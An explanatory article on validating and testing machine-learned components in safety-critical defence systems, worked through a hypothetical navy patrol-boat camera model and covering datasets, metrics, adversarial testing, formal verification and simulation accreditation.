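# Validating learning systems in safety-critical defence software and accumulating evidence as they run and change

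## Why is a learning system hard to validate once and for all?

A learning system is software that gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers collect examples, and a training program adjusts the parameters of a model (often millions of numbers in a neural network) until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Armed forces use such models in vehicles, aircraft and vessels that steer themselves, for instance to recognise objects in camera images. Some of this software is safety-critical, meaning that people can die if it fails.

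Validation means showing that a safety-critical system is fit for its job before a force puts it into service. Traditionally it ends with a decision about one particular design, which does not suit a system with a learned component. Nobody can read the model's rules off the source code, because the decision logic comes from patterns in the training data, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers also retrain, and each retraining yields a different model. A test result therefore describes only the version tested, and it applies to the next version only if someone can argue that it carries over. Even two training runs on identical data can produce different models, a possibility that the department requires test planners to consider.

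In a hypothetical example, a navy operates ten uncrewed patrol boats that each run for 2,000 hours a year, or 20,000 hours across the fleet. A model on each boat detects small craft, such as dinghies, kayaks and skiffs, in camera images, and the steering software uses the detections to avoid them. The developers update the model every month with images from recent patrols. The navy will accept at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of running, where a dangerous failure means the model misses a small craft and the boat holds a course that could hit it.

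### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits the way people will use it in its real setting. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the navy specifies that the camera model must find 95 per cent of small craft within 500 metres in daylight. Testers can verify that by counting detections in a set of labelled images. The model may pass and the boats may still be unfit for their work if the craft they need to avoid are mostly out at night, or if 500 metres leaves a fast boat too little room to turn.

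Accreditation is an official decision, and in US defence practice the term applies mainly to simulations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines it as certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. An official who accredits a harbour simulator for rehearsing collision avoidance has not accredited it for estimating how often the camera misses a kayak in fog. The word "model" is easy to misread in these documents, since the 2024 document uses it for any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system. It is clearer to call a representation of the world a simulation and keep "model" for the trained component.

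The term "validation" is more misleading because it has three meanings that can all appear in one project. A reader who confuses them may mistake a weak result for a strong one.

Machine learning engineers use "validation" for a step inside training. They hold back some of the data, check the unfinished model against it, and adjust the settings of the training process (the hyperparameters) until the score improves. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson stress that the development team does this itself to calibrate the training algorithm, whereas in software engineering validation means an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its intended users' needs. Terms also differ between countries. The US Department of Defense calls the data used in this step "validation datasets", while the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, *JSP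 936 Part 1* (2024), uses "test data" for much the same thing and "verification data" for the set that a separate team uses. So a supplier who reports that the boats' model scored 97 per cent in validation may have told the navy very little, because the developers chose the settings that made the score high.

Validation in the second sense means checking that the model is fit for use on a particular boat, with that boat's speed, cameras, steering and waters. Ashmore and colleagues point out that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. For example, a detector that works well on a slow harbour launch may react too late on a fast patrol boat.

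The third sense of validation applies to simulations and means determining how accurately a simulation represents the real world for its intended use. The Department of Defense requires validators to record which version of the simulation they examined and for what use. If validation succeeds, the navy learns how far to trust results from its harbour simulator, but nothing yet about the camera model, which may not exist at that stage.

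### Frozen models and online learning

A frozen model has parameters that do not change while it is in use. Developers may replace it with a retrained one, but between releases every boat runs the same model. Online learning changes the model during use, based on the data it receives. If the ten patrol boats learned online separately, their models would start out identical and then diverge as each boat encountered different waters and traffic. After a few weeks the navy would have ten different models to assess, none of which testers had seen.

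Developers usually retrain a frozen model between releases. The Ministry of Defence describes the ordinary cycle, in which developers train, verify, package and release a model, watch how it performs, and collect new data for the next round. Ashmore and colleagues expect some applications to need weekly or even nightly updates, and they treat online learning as a special case of updating. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the difficulties of online learning as "not yet widespread". A writer in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) classes systems that keep learning in operation separately, as "Learning AI".

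This cycle is useful to anyone responsible for safety because each release is a fixed version that someone can refuse before it goes into use. Testers can repeat a test on the same model, an official can hold back a bad version, and a depot can reinstall last month's. Online learning removes the interval between changing the model and relying on the change. The Ministry of Defence does not forbid online learning, but where a system will change in place, it asks that the plans cover how the programme will control and assure those changes. The Department of Defense asks test planners to state when, how and how often models are trained, including whether any training happens during test events. Its manual also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for it mature.

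In most designs, a frozen model returns the same output for the same input, but it is still unpredictable because nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will go wrong.

### The problem as QinetiQ's engineers stated it in 2019

In a 2019 conference paper, *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs argued that these systems have no stable end state to test against by traditional methods. The three were engineers at QinetiQ, a British defence company that runs test ranges for the Ministry of Defence. A test shows how a system behaves at one point in time. If the system adapts, it may learn from the test, so running the same test again can give a different result. They asked how anyone can judge whether a system is fit to deploy when its behaviour changes in response to testing. For example, a patrol boat that kept learning while in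 use would probably get better at dealing with orange dinghies after a week of trials against them. If a tester then repeated Monday's runs, the results would partly reflect what the boat had learned during the week.

Their phrase "no stable baseline" also covers changes that have little to do with learning. Requirements and ideas about how to employ an autonomous system keep changing while engineers develop it, so a new increment may reach its acceptance tests just as users revise what they want from it. The Department of Defense gives an older example, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb. Engineers designed it for static targets such as buildings, and its users later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The people operating a crewed system manage much of that adaptation, but the department expects testers to bear the burden of showing that a new use of an autonomous system works. If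 the navy moves its boats from a harbour to an open coast, the case for the camera model's fitness no longer holds, even though none of the model's parameters have changed.

Figueiredo and colleagues also asked for models that can be validated and can "support cumulative run-time testing and evidence gathering". Run-time evidence is data recorded while the system runs, whether in simulation, in trials or in service. It is unclear which models they meant, because the paper uses the word both for simulations and for descriptions of the autonomy itself, and the next sentence is about training data. The demand is reasonable on either reading. A simulation has to be credible before its results can count, and a trained model has to produce records that can be combined. They also worried about the records because the people who label training images make mistakes. For example, if a labeller misses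 a kayak, a model that misses it too is scored as correct.

At exactly the permitted rate, the patrol boats would have one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours on average, or two in the fleet's 20,000 hours a year. With monthly updates, each version runs for only about 1,667 hours, too little time to show that it meets the target, so evidence has to accumulate across versions. The navy can count the hours that earlier versions ran only if it has some reason to think the new version behaves like them. Retesting after each update may provide such a reason.

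The 2019 statement that these systems lack a stable end state "by their very nature" is wrong for frozen models, which testers can retest days later and know have not changed. Freezing prevents behaviour from changing under test, but it leaves the changes between releases, the changes in use and the number of possible situations. Figueiredo and colleagues conceded that systems that do not adapt are also difficult to validate, since even simple vision-based obstacle avoidance quickly generates an almost infinite set of possibilities. The Department of Defense puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates in the billions to trillions.

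QinetiQ had a commercial interest in the remedies the paper proposed, which included a five-step progression from simulation to live trials and a rule-based guard over the learned functions. The paper's description of the problem does not depend on those remedies.

### Online learning in the US guidebook of 2025

The Department of Defense published its guidebook for testing military autonomous systems in September 2025. It is mainly for independent government teams that do developmental testing, the testing that accompanies design and engineering, and secondarily for industry. It covers whole systems that act physically in the world, whether their decisions come from machine learning or complex programmed rules, but not business software or decision aids. The guidance is not binding, and the department expects to revise it often.

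The department calls online learning "dynamic learning" there and describes it as a long-term goal for systems that use AI. Such a system can modify itself after deployment, so testers have to examine both how it performs today and how well it adapts, and their results provide "only a snapshot" of performance and trustworthiness. The department gives the example of a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. An observer might barely notice the change, but testers would still need to establish whether the lesson was sensible and how it affects missions across other brown ground.

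The risks that the department lists include drift and catastrophic forgetting, both now standard terms. By drift, it means that a system's performance moves away from what its users need over time, in some conditions. In catastrophic forgetting, later learning replaces nearly all of the initial training. A neural network keeps everything it has learned in the same set of parameters, so an adjustment that improves its handling of new examples can worsen its handling of old ones. If a situation never comes up in the new data, the training does nothing to correct this. The department therefore worries most about rare but highly important situations that everyday use does not cover. Suppose the patrol boats learned online through a clear summer among busy marinas. Their average detection rate could rise month after month while they lost the ability to detect a kayak in fog, and the service record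 would not reveal the loss until fog returned in November.

Both risks also arise outside online learning. The Ministry of Defence wants testers to look for them whenever developers update a model with new training data, which happens every month for the patrol boats. Drift can also affect a model that nobody has updated, because its inputs change, such as when the seasons change, salt builds up on a lens or a new type of craft becomes popular. In the broad sense, drift is any change over time in the inputs or the model that makes earlier test results less representative.

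The guidebook warns of the risk of fielding a static system where an adaptive one would have served better, since an enemy can learn to exploit predictable behaviour. It also counts needlessly heavy testing as a drawback, and it does not conclude that forces should avoid online learning. That seems fair, though a monthly release already addresses part of the concern about predictability. An opponent who finds a hull shape that the camera misses might have only a few weeks to use it, if the developers notice the gap. Assurance remains an open problem. *White paper* (2026), an account of how civilian research passes into defence, reports that continual adaptation still creates difficulties beyond those of static models, and that existing safety certification frameworks assume deterministic systems.

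### Two senses of software integrity

Figueiredo and colleagues listed "software integrity regarding the models" among their challenges but did not define "integrity", which has two established meanings. In safety engineering, it is the degree of confidence that software will perform its safety functions. Ashmore and colleagues use this meaning when they describe a "high-integrity monitor" that checks the output of a lower-integrity component. In security, integrity means freedom from unauthorised or unrecorded change. The Ministry of Defence applies the traditional security trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI. Dstl extends the concern to training data, because an adversary who alters a small amount of it can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour only in very specific circumstances.

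A model can have either kind of integrity without the other. The file on a patrol boat may match the developers' copy bit for bit and still contain a model that misses every kayak. Testers may also have high confidence in a model that isn't the one on the boat, because a technician loaded last month's file or someone tampered with the new one. Twelve updates a year on ten boats make 120 installations, and after each one the test results apply only if the boat is running the version the testers assessed.

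## How is a trained model tested before it is fielded?

Before the model exists, testers write down its operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. Every later test result applies only to those conditions. For the patrol boats, the domain might be coastal water by day and night, waves up to 1.5 metres, fog with visibility down to 600 metres, and speeds up to 30 knots. Leaving out night fog would make testing much easier, but the boats would then have to stay in harbour on foggy nights.

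The next step is to turn the hazard into a requirement on the model. The navy's limit of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours applies to the whole boat, but the model only receives images. Suppose a boat finds itself on a collision course with a small craft once every 20 hours, or 500 times in 10,000 hours. The model may miss the craft only once in those 500 encounters, so it has to succeed in 99.8 per cent of them. A 95 per cent success rate would allow 25 dangerous failures. The requirement also needs a time limit. If the boat is travelling at 30 knots, starts 500 metres from the craft and needs the last 200 metres to turn clear, the model has about 19 seconds to report the craft. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, sets out this step more formally.

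The encounter rate is the weak point of this calculation, because it is a guess until the boats have logged some patrols. Near a busy marina, the rate might be one an hour, and the same limit would then require the model to succeed in 99.99 per cent of encounters.

### Four datasets and who may see them

Before training a model on raw images, developers usually remove corrupt images, fix wrong labels, put the data on a common scale and sometimes add synthetic images, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). They then divide the data, typically setting aside 10 to 30 per cent for testing. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four datasets.

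| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training program fits the model's parameters to it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and tune the hyperparameters | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both sides measure the trained model on it | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance on it | Testers only |

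Developers are not allowed to see the independent test set because they would end up fitting the model to it, even unintentionally. Anyone who can look at the images the model missed will collect more training images like them, or choose settings that detect them. The score then rises more on those images than on the craft the boats will meet. Scores alone can also leak information if testers report results on the same set month after month.

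Although the independent test set is withheld from developers, the department requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. This access also lets testers check for overlap. The manual requires that the independent set share no instance with the other three. This is a weak condition for video, since two frames taken half a second apart are different images of the same kayak on the same wave. Dividing a patrol's frames at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's score by rewarding memorisation. Dividing the data by patrol, or by harbour and month, avoids most of this overlap.

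The independent set must also resemble operational conditions. The Department of Defense wants it to draw on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and to include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data. It should grow over time. Real and synthetic data are both acceptable, but synthetic data need extra checks. If developers add artificial fog to clear images, for example, the model may learn to handle that fog but still fail in real fog. The department suggests comparing the statistical structure of real and synthetic data, and checking during training whether the model performs differently on them. A statistical match is only partial reassurance, because nobody knows in advance which features the model will rely on.

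The proportions of different scenes in the training data also matter. Testers use the word "giraffing" for models that report giraffes in pictures without any, because the training data contained too many giraffes and too few empty scenes. A model for detecting boats that was trained mostly on pictures of dinghies could report wave crests as dinghies for the same reason. Defence policy requires verification, validation and accreditation of such data, but as of February 2025 the department had not yet issued official guidance on how to comply.

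### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, because test procedures for both are immature. A reinforcement learning model makes a sequence of choices, and there may be no label for whether any single choice was right. It often generates its own training data by acting in a simulation, so there is no fixed set of examples to divide into four. The obvious way to score it is by the reward it was trained to maximise, but a tester who does this will not notice if the reward was badly chosen. With generative models, many different outputs can be acceptable, so a tester cannot simply count matches with a label. The manual therefore covers the patrol boats' camera model but would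 not cover a steering model trained by reinforcement learning.

The department had not revised the manual by July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, the Department of War, has entries up to that month and lists no changes to the manual since its original date of 9 December 2024. Revision seems likely. The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The department also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that it planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of 2026, according to the status notes to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

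These rules may not be fully enforced. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list, and that some remaining staff were covering fields they did not know. Officials cited in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) said that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

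### Why two training runs give two models

To train a model, a program runs it on some examples, measures the errors with a formula called the objective function, adjusts the parameters to reduce them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Only the objective function guides this search, so the Department of Defense wants testers to know which one the developers chose. If it penalises a missed kayak no more than a false alarm from a wave, the search will accept missed kayaks in exchange for fewer false alarms.

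Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because training usually involves chance. The parameters start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and processors working in parallel may round their sums differently. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and small early differences determine which one a run reaches. Two runs of the boats' model might both find 98 per cent of the craft in a test set but miss different ones, and one of the resulting models could perform much worse in fog.

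Differences between training runs matter even within a single release, because developers commonly choose the best configuration and then use it to train a new model on the combined training and validation data. The earlier validation scores were measured on the models trained before it.

### Measuring the model on its own

Testers can now run the finished model on images it has never seen. Suppose the independent set contains 3,000 small craft, each in one image taken while a boat would still have room to turn. The model detects 2,940 of them but also reports 560 craft where there are only wave crests, buoys and gulls.

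Recall is the share of real craft that the model reports, here 2,940 of 3,000, or 98 per cent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 2,940 of 3,500, or 84 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless when craft are rare. If 3,000 images in 100,000 contained a craft, a model that never reported one would be 97 per cent accurate.

Developers can usually raise recall by lowering the score at which the model reports a craft, but this also produces more false alarms. Recall matters most for the hazard in this example, but false alarms can also cause accidents, for instance if the boat swerves to avoid gulls. Some published scores hide this trade-off. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 90 per cent for this model. It would be the same for a model with 84 per cent recall and 98 per cent precision, which would miss 480 craft instead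 of 60. The department warns that few decision makers would consider two such models equally good.

Testers also check robustness, the degree to which the output stays correct when the input changes. A change too small for a person to notice can alter a learned model's answer. Metamorphic testing can reveal this without labelled images, by checking whether the output responds as expected when testers alter the input. Darkening a picture slightly should leave the detections where they were, and mirroring it should mirror them. If the model detects a dinghy in the original picture but not in the mirrored one, the testers have found a fault.

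### How an average hides night fog

The 98 per cent is an estimate from a sample. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* craft, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 3,000, the interval is 98 per cent plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, or 97.5 to 98.5 per cent. If testers drew many samples of this size under the same conditions, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

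Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 craft appear at night in fog, and the model finds 54 of them, or 90 per cent. The simple formula works badly for small samples with rates near 100 per cent, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. Here it runs from roughly 80 to 95 per cent, so the true miss rate in night fog could be anywhere from about one in twenty to one in five.

The higher miss rate in night fog barely affects the average. Craft in night fog make up 2 per cent of all craft and 10 per cent of the misses, and a model that missed all 60 of these craft would still score 96.2 per cent overall.

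The requirement of 99.8 per cent applies to encounters, and the camera takes many images during each one. In clear weather, a wave may hide a dinghy in one image but not the next, so the model may miss 2 per cent of images but almost no encounters. In fog, whatever makes a kayak hard to see in one image is still there in the next, so in the worst case a craft missed once is missed throughout the approach. If night fog accounts for 2 per cent of the 500 encounters in 10,000 hours, there are ten such encounters, and missing 10 per cent of them uses up the navy's allowance of one dangerous failure. Given the interval, the true figure could be anywhere from half to twice the allowance.

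Adding test data from fog would help more than adding data overall. Narrowing the uncertainty in the night-fog result to plus or minus 2 points would take about 860 craft that are reasonably independent of one another. Sixty kayaks photographed on the same three nights share the same fog, so the real uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. Testers therefore need to set separate requirements for each dangerous condition and count the examples in each before they look at any total.

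### Errors in the labels

All these figures depend on the labels being right, but labellers are most likely to overlook a craft in the images where the model is most likely to miss it. Suppose the night fog images contain 66 craft, and the labellers and the model both missed the same six. The labels then show only 60 craft, of which the model found 54, so the test report gives a recall of 90 per cent when the true figure is 54 of 66, or 82 per cent.

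Labelling mistakes can also make the model look worse than it is. If it finds a kayak that the labeller overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false alarm, which lowers the model's measured precision. Testers can recheck every disagreement between model and label, but they will miss errors that the two share. Catching those requires an outside source of truth. In a trial, the navy could put a satellite positioning tracker on each kayak and use the log to work out where it should appear in each image, whether or not anyone can see it there.

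### Covering combinations of conditions

Fog at night is one of many combinations of conditions. Ten factors, such as light, visibility, waves, type of craft, distance and dirt on the lens, with three values each, can combine in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. No test set will contain a useful number of examples of every combination.

Combinatorial testing covers the interactions between a few factors at a time, rather than every combination of all the factors. For example, ten factors with three values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 405. Each test scene includes a value for every factor, so it covers 45 of these combinations, and about 15 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. The Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing among its methods. It also suggests a related measure of whether test data are sufficient, which compares the interactions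 in a dataset with those in the operating environment.

The method comes from ordinary software, where a fault triggered by two settings tends to appear whenever the two occur together. A learned model, however, can find one kayak in night fog and miss the next, so a single image per combination proves very little. Putting 60 craft in each of the 15 scenes requires 900 craft, and the interval for each scene is still as wide as the one for night fog above. Testing pairs can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a low grey kayak at night in fog. Coverage is most useful for exposing gaps in the test set. If the set contains no skiff at dusk with salt on the lens, the test provides no evidence about that case, whatever the overall score.

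### Adversarial testing

Testing on random samples gives an estimate of how often the model fails in the conditions sampled, but an opponent does not choose conditions at random. The department therefore requires live-fire testing, which examines how systems survive attack, to include four kinds of attack on AI. Evasion alters the model's input so that it gives the wrong answer. Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or test the model. Interrogation means questioning the system to learn about it, and extraction means drawing information out of it.

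A tester with access to the model's parameters can search directly for changes to an image that make the model miss an object. Starting from an image in which the model detects a skiff, the tester calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the detection score, changes the pixels to lower the score, and repeats until the model no longer detects the skiff. The altered image may look unchanged to a person. An enemy cannot edit the model's camera feed as easily, so a more realistic test uses paint or netting on a real hull, which has to fool the model from several angles and through spray.

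Adversarial testing finds weaknesses to fix, but its results are hard to express as a failure rate. One pattern that fools the model proves that a weakness exists, but the navy can't infer from it how often boats will encounter that weakness, since that depends on the enemy. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence still, and it can't certify that no weaknesses remain, because another team might search longer or know a better method.

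### Formal verification and the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region, whereas tests check only chosen inputs. The best-known case for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original design relied on a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance, bearing and heading of the intruding aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

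*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given pattern of which units pass their input on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can check whether any input in the region breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them by leaving each unit undecided until the calculation forces a choice. It ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

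For 42 of the networks, the team proved that the system will not give "clear of conflict" as its best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The proof applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead and heading almost directly towards the aircraft, with both flying at more than 950 feet per second. It covers every combination of values inside those limits but nothing outside them, such as an intruder at 1,900 feet. Reluplex also found counterexamples to some of the other properties.

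Such a proof has further limits. It assumes the five numbers are correct, so a faulty sensor can still lead to a collision. Most verification tools calculate with exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses rounded ones. The Department of Defense notes that the differences can introduce errors. A proof also holds for only one set of parameters, so the patrol boats would need a new proof each month.

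Models that take camera images are harder to verify. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, whereas an image has a number for every pixel, and nobody can write down the region that contains all pictures of kayaks. Verifiers can prove something narrower, such as that no change of brightness below a stated size makes the model miss the kayak in one particular picture. This rules out a whole family of evasions, but only for that picture.

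The tools have become much more powerful. The department's 2025 guidebook cites Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Since 2020 developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, where the ACAS Xu properties are now a routine benchmark. The tool α,β-CROWN won each year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates upper and lower limits on what each layer can output, and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to show whether a property holds. It can verify the behaviour of some image networks with millions of parameters under small changes to given pictures. For the patrol boats, the most useful target for a proof is probably a small component with a few numerical inputs, such as one that chooses a turn from the distance and bearing of a detected craft.

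### Testing inside the system

Once a model has passed its tests alone, it is tested in the boat. The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate it with the other components, any other models and the people who work with it, on the planned operational hardware. Developers may have compressed the model to fit that hardware, which can change its behaviour.

Testers should check how long the model takes on the boat's computer. If it takes 1.5 seconds per image, a boat at 30 knots travels another 23 metres before the answer arrives. The surrounding software can also make the model's misses more serious. Suppose the steering program ignores a craft until the model has reported it in three consecutive images, which is a sensible way to avoid reacting to gulls. If misses were independent, a recall of 98 per cent would give a 94 per cent chance of three reports in the first three images.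 At the 90 per cent recall for night fog, the chance would be 73 per cent. The boat gets more chances as it closes in, but each one uses up some of the 19 seconds.

Sometimes testers can test only the whole system, because the supplier does not let the government query the model separately. A failed run is then harder to diagnose, since the testers may not be able to tell whether the camera, the model or the steering program was at fault. In such cases, the Department of Defense advises designing tests around the ways learned models tend to fail, including sensitivity to small changes in input and poor worst-case performance.

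System tests are also slow. A trials team can put a remotely controlled kayak in front of a boat to see whether the boat turns, which no set of images can show. But at ten approaches a night, 500 approaches would take 50 foggy nights, and the team would have to repeat them for every version of the model it wanted to test this way.

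## When can simulation stand in for live trials?

If each of those 500 foggy approaches lasts two minutes, one computer could simulate them all in about 17 hours, and ten computers could do it in less than two hours. Running the simulation faster than real time is riskier, because some decision software works properly only at normal speed, as the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems.

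The navy cannot test some situations in live trials, however much time it has. Testers cannot put a swimmer in front of a boat that may not detect him. They rarely have an enemy's attack craft to practise against, and rehearsing a secret tactic in open water may reveal it to observers. They also could not stage all 59,049 combinations of light, visibility, waves and the other factors. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) also lists rare events, extreme weather and unexpected user behaviour as worth simulating.

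But every simulated result depends on the simulated fog, water and kayaks resembling real ones in the ways that affect how the boat behaves. If the simulated kayaks are slightly too bright, all 500 runs err in the same direction, and another 50,000 would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes random error, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic error, which does not. Testers therefore need separate evidence that the simulation is realistic enough, and most of it has to come from live trials.

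### Accreditation for a stated use

The US Department of Defense's general policy, Instruction 5000.61 of September 2024, requires verification, validation and accreditation of the simulations that support the department's decisions. For the harbour simulator, verification means checking that the program produces the fog its developers specified. Validation means checking whether that fog limits a camera's view about as much as real fog would at sea, and accreditation means deciding whether to rely on the simulator for a particular job.

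The statement of that job has to specify the kind of problem, how testers will run the simulation and what type of output they will use. For the patrol boats, it might read: "to help decide whether to field this release, estimate the share of small craft reported in time, from 2,000 randomly varied approaches in daytime fog". That would not cover night fog or a study of the boats' fuel use.

The navy may not be able to validate everything in the simulator itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a US simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain. The US Navy could therefore validate its own simulated boat but not the simulated enemy skiffs around it.

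Manual 5000.102, the 2024 document on operational testing, applies when simulated results replace live data that a test would otherwise require. The Department of Defense allows this when real threats or friendly forces are unavailable, or when scale, safety or the limits of the test range rule out a live trial. The military's independent test agency accredits the simulation for operational tests. It sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept, because testers who have already seen a gap of 6 percentage points between simulated and live results may be tempted to accept it. For major programmes, the agency must accredit the simulation before the runs that will be used as test evidence, unless the department's test director grants a waiver.

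The manual also forbids validating a simulation with the data that developers used to create, fit or train it. If developers adjusted the simulated fog until it matched recordings from March, a match with those recordings shows only that the adjustment worked. Validators need recordings that the developers did not use, such as ones from April.

The US Army can accredit a simulation for a class of applications, but operational testers must repeat the process for each new use, according to the Department of Defense. Good records make repeating it less work, since validators can concentrate on what has changed.

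### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Defence testers sort simulations by how much of the exercise is real. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. In a constructive test, both are simulated. These categories fit an uncrewed boat awkwardly, because its operator is software that can run on either a real boat or a simulated one. Testers can move the software unchanged between the two and see where its behaviour differs.

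Testers can also link the three kinds. Figueiredo and colleagues report that QinetiQ connected its range in the Hebrides to simulators at Farnborough, about 900 kilometres away, and demonstrated the link in March 2019. They propose five steps for testing an armed autonomous aircraft that works with crewed fast jets.

| Step | What is real | What is simulated | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
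| 1 | Nothing, apart from any recordings of earlier trials | The autonomous aircraft, the jets and the range | Faults in the scenarios and the software, found at no risk |
| 2 | Other aircraft, sending live data | The autonomous aircraft, with its software on a laboratory rig | How the software copes with the irregularities of real data |
| 3 | The autonomous aircraft, with no crewed aircraft in its airspace | The jets, with real pilots in simulators | How the software behaves in flight |
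| 4 | The autonomous aircraft and the jets, in separate airspace | A copy of the autonomous aircraft, fed with live data | How closely the simulated aircraft follows the real one |
| 5 | The same aircraft, flying closer together by stages | As in step 4 | How the aircraft behave at more realistic distances |

Step 2 can repeat the cases from step 1 with live data in place of synthetic data, so if the software behaves differently, the data are the likely cause. The testers keep the recordings and replay them after each software fix. In step 4, the areas are far enough apart that the weapon's danger zone cannot reach the jets as long as the autonomous aircraft stays inside its own area. Controllers end the flight if they lose control of the autonomous aircraft.

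The order makes sense because early mistakes do little harm and the risk to people rises only as evidence accumulates. The paper is weaker on the decisions between steps. Testers reduce the separation as their confidence grows, but the paper gives no rule for how much evidence justifies a given reduction. It was also a proposal, without results from a system that had completed all five steps. The links approved by 2019 carried data only from live trials into simulations, but step 3 needs data to flow the other way so that simulated jets appear to an aircraft in flight.

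Step 3 would also be harder for the patrol boats than for QinetiQ's aircraft. Aircraft that work as a team exchange messages about their positions, and a simulator can send the same kind of messages. The boats' camera model takes images as input, so testers would have to add a convincing kayak to live video, with the right spray, shadow and motion. They could instead send simulated detections straight to the steering program, which would test the steering on real water but not the camera model.

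### Comparing matched runs

To compare the simulator with the sea, testers need runs under the same conditions in both. Suppose the navy makes 200 live approaches to a remotely controlled kayak and logs the light, waves, speed and distance each time. The testers then recreate each approach in the simulator and run the same version of the model on the simulated images. The model detects the kayak in time in 192 of the 200 simulated approaches (96 per cent) and 180 of the 200 live ones (90 per cent).

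The gap is 6 percentage points. Treating the two sets as independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

or 6 plus or minus 5 points, which gives about 1 to 11. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, so the simulator is probably too easy. The effect looks larger when expressed in misses, since the model missed 4 per cent of the kayaks in simulation and 10 per cent at sea.

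With the same percentages but only 50 approaches of each kind, the interval would run from about −4 to 16 points. A standard test would then find no significant difference, and a reader might mistakenly call the simulator validated when the trial was too small to detect the simulator's error. The Department of Defense treats such tests as a guide to the decision and wants experts to judge whether a difference matters in practice.

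A better criterion sets the largest acceptable gap between the simulated and live rates in advance and requires the whole interval to fall within it. If the limit is 3 points and both true rates are about 93 per cent, testers need roughly 1,000 runs of each kind for an even chance of passing, even with a perfect simulator. Simulated runs are cheap, so testers could do tens of thousands of them and only about 500 live runs. The navy's requirement allows one missed encounter in 500, so an error of even one percentage point is five times the allowance. Testers can use a simulator this accurate to find failures and rank versions of the model, but not to show that the boats meet the requirement.

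Because each live approach has a simulated twin, testers can also ask whether the model failed on the same kayaks.

| | Detected at sea | Missed at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in simulation | 176 | 16 |
| Missed in simulation | 4 | 4 |

The model missed 20 kayaks at sea, and the simulator reproduced only four of those misses. That is more worrying than the 6-point gap, because two totals can agree by accident. For example, if the simulator made fog too easy and sun glare too hard, the errors might cancel out.

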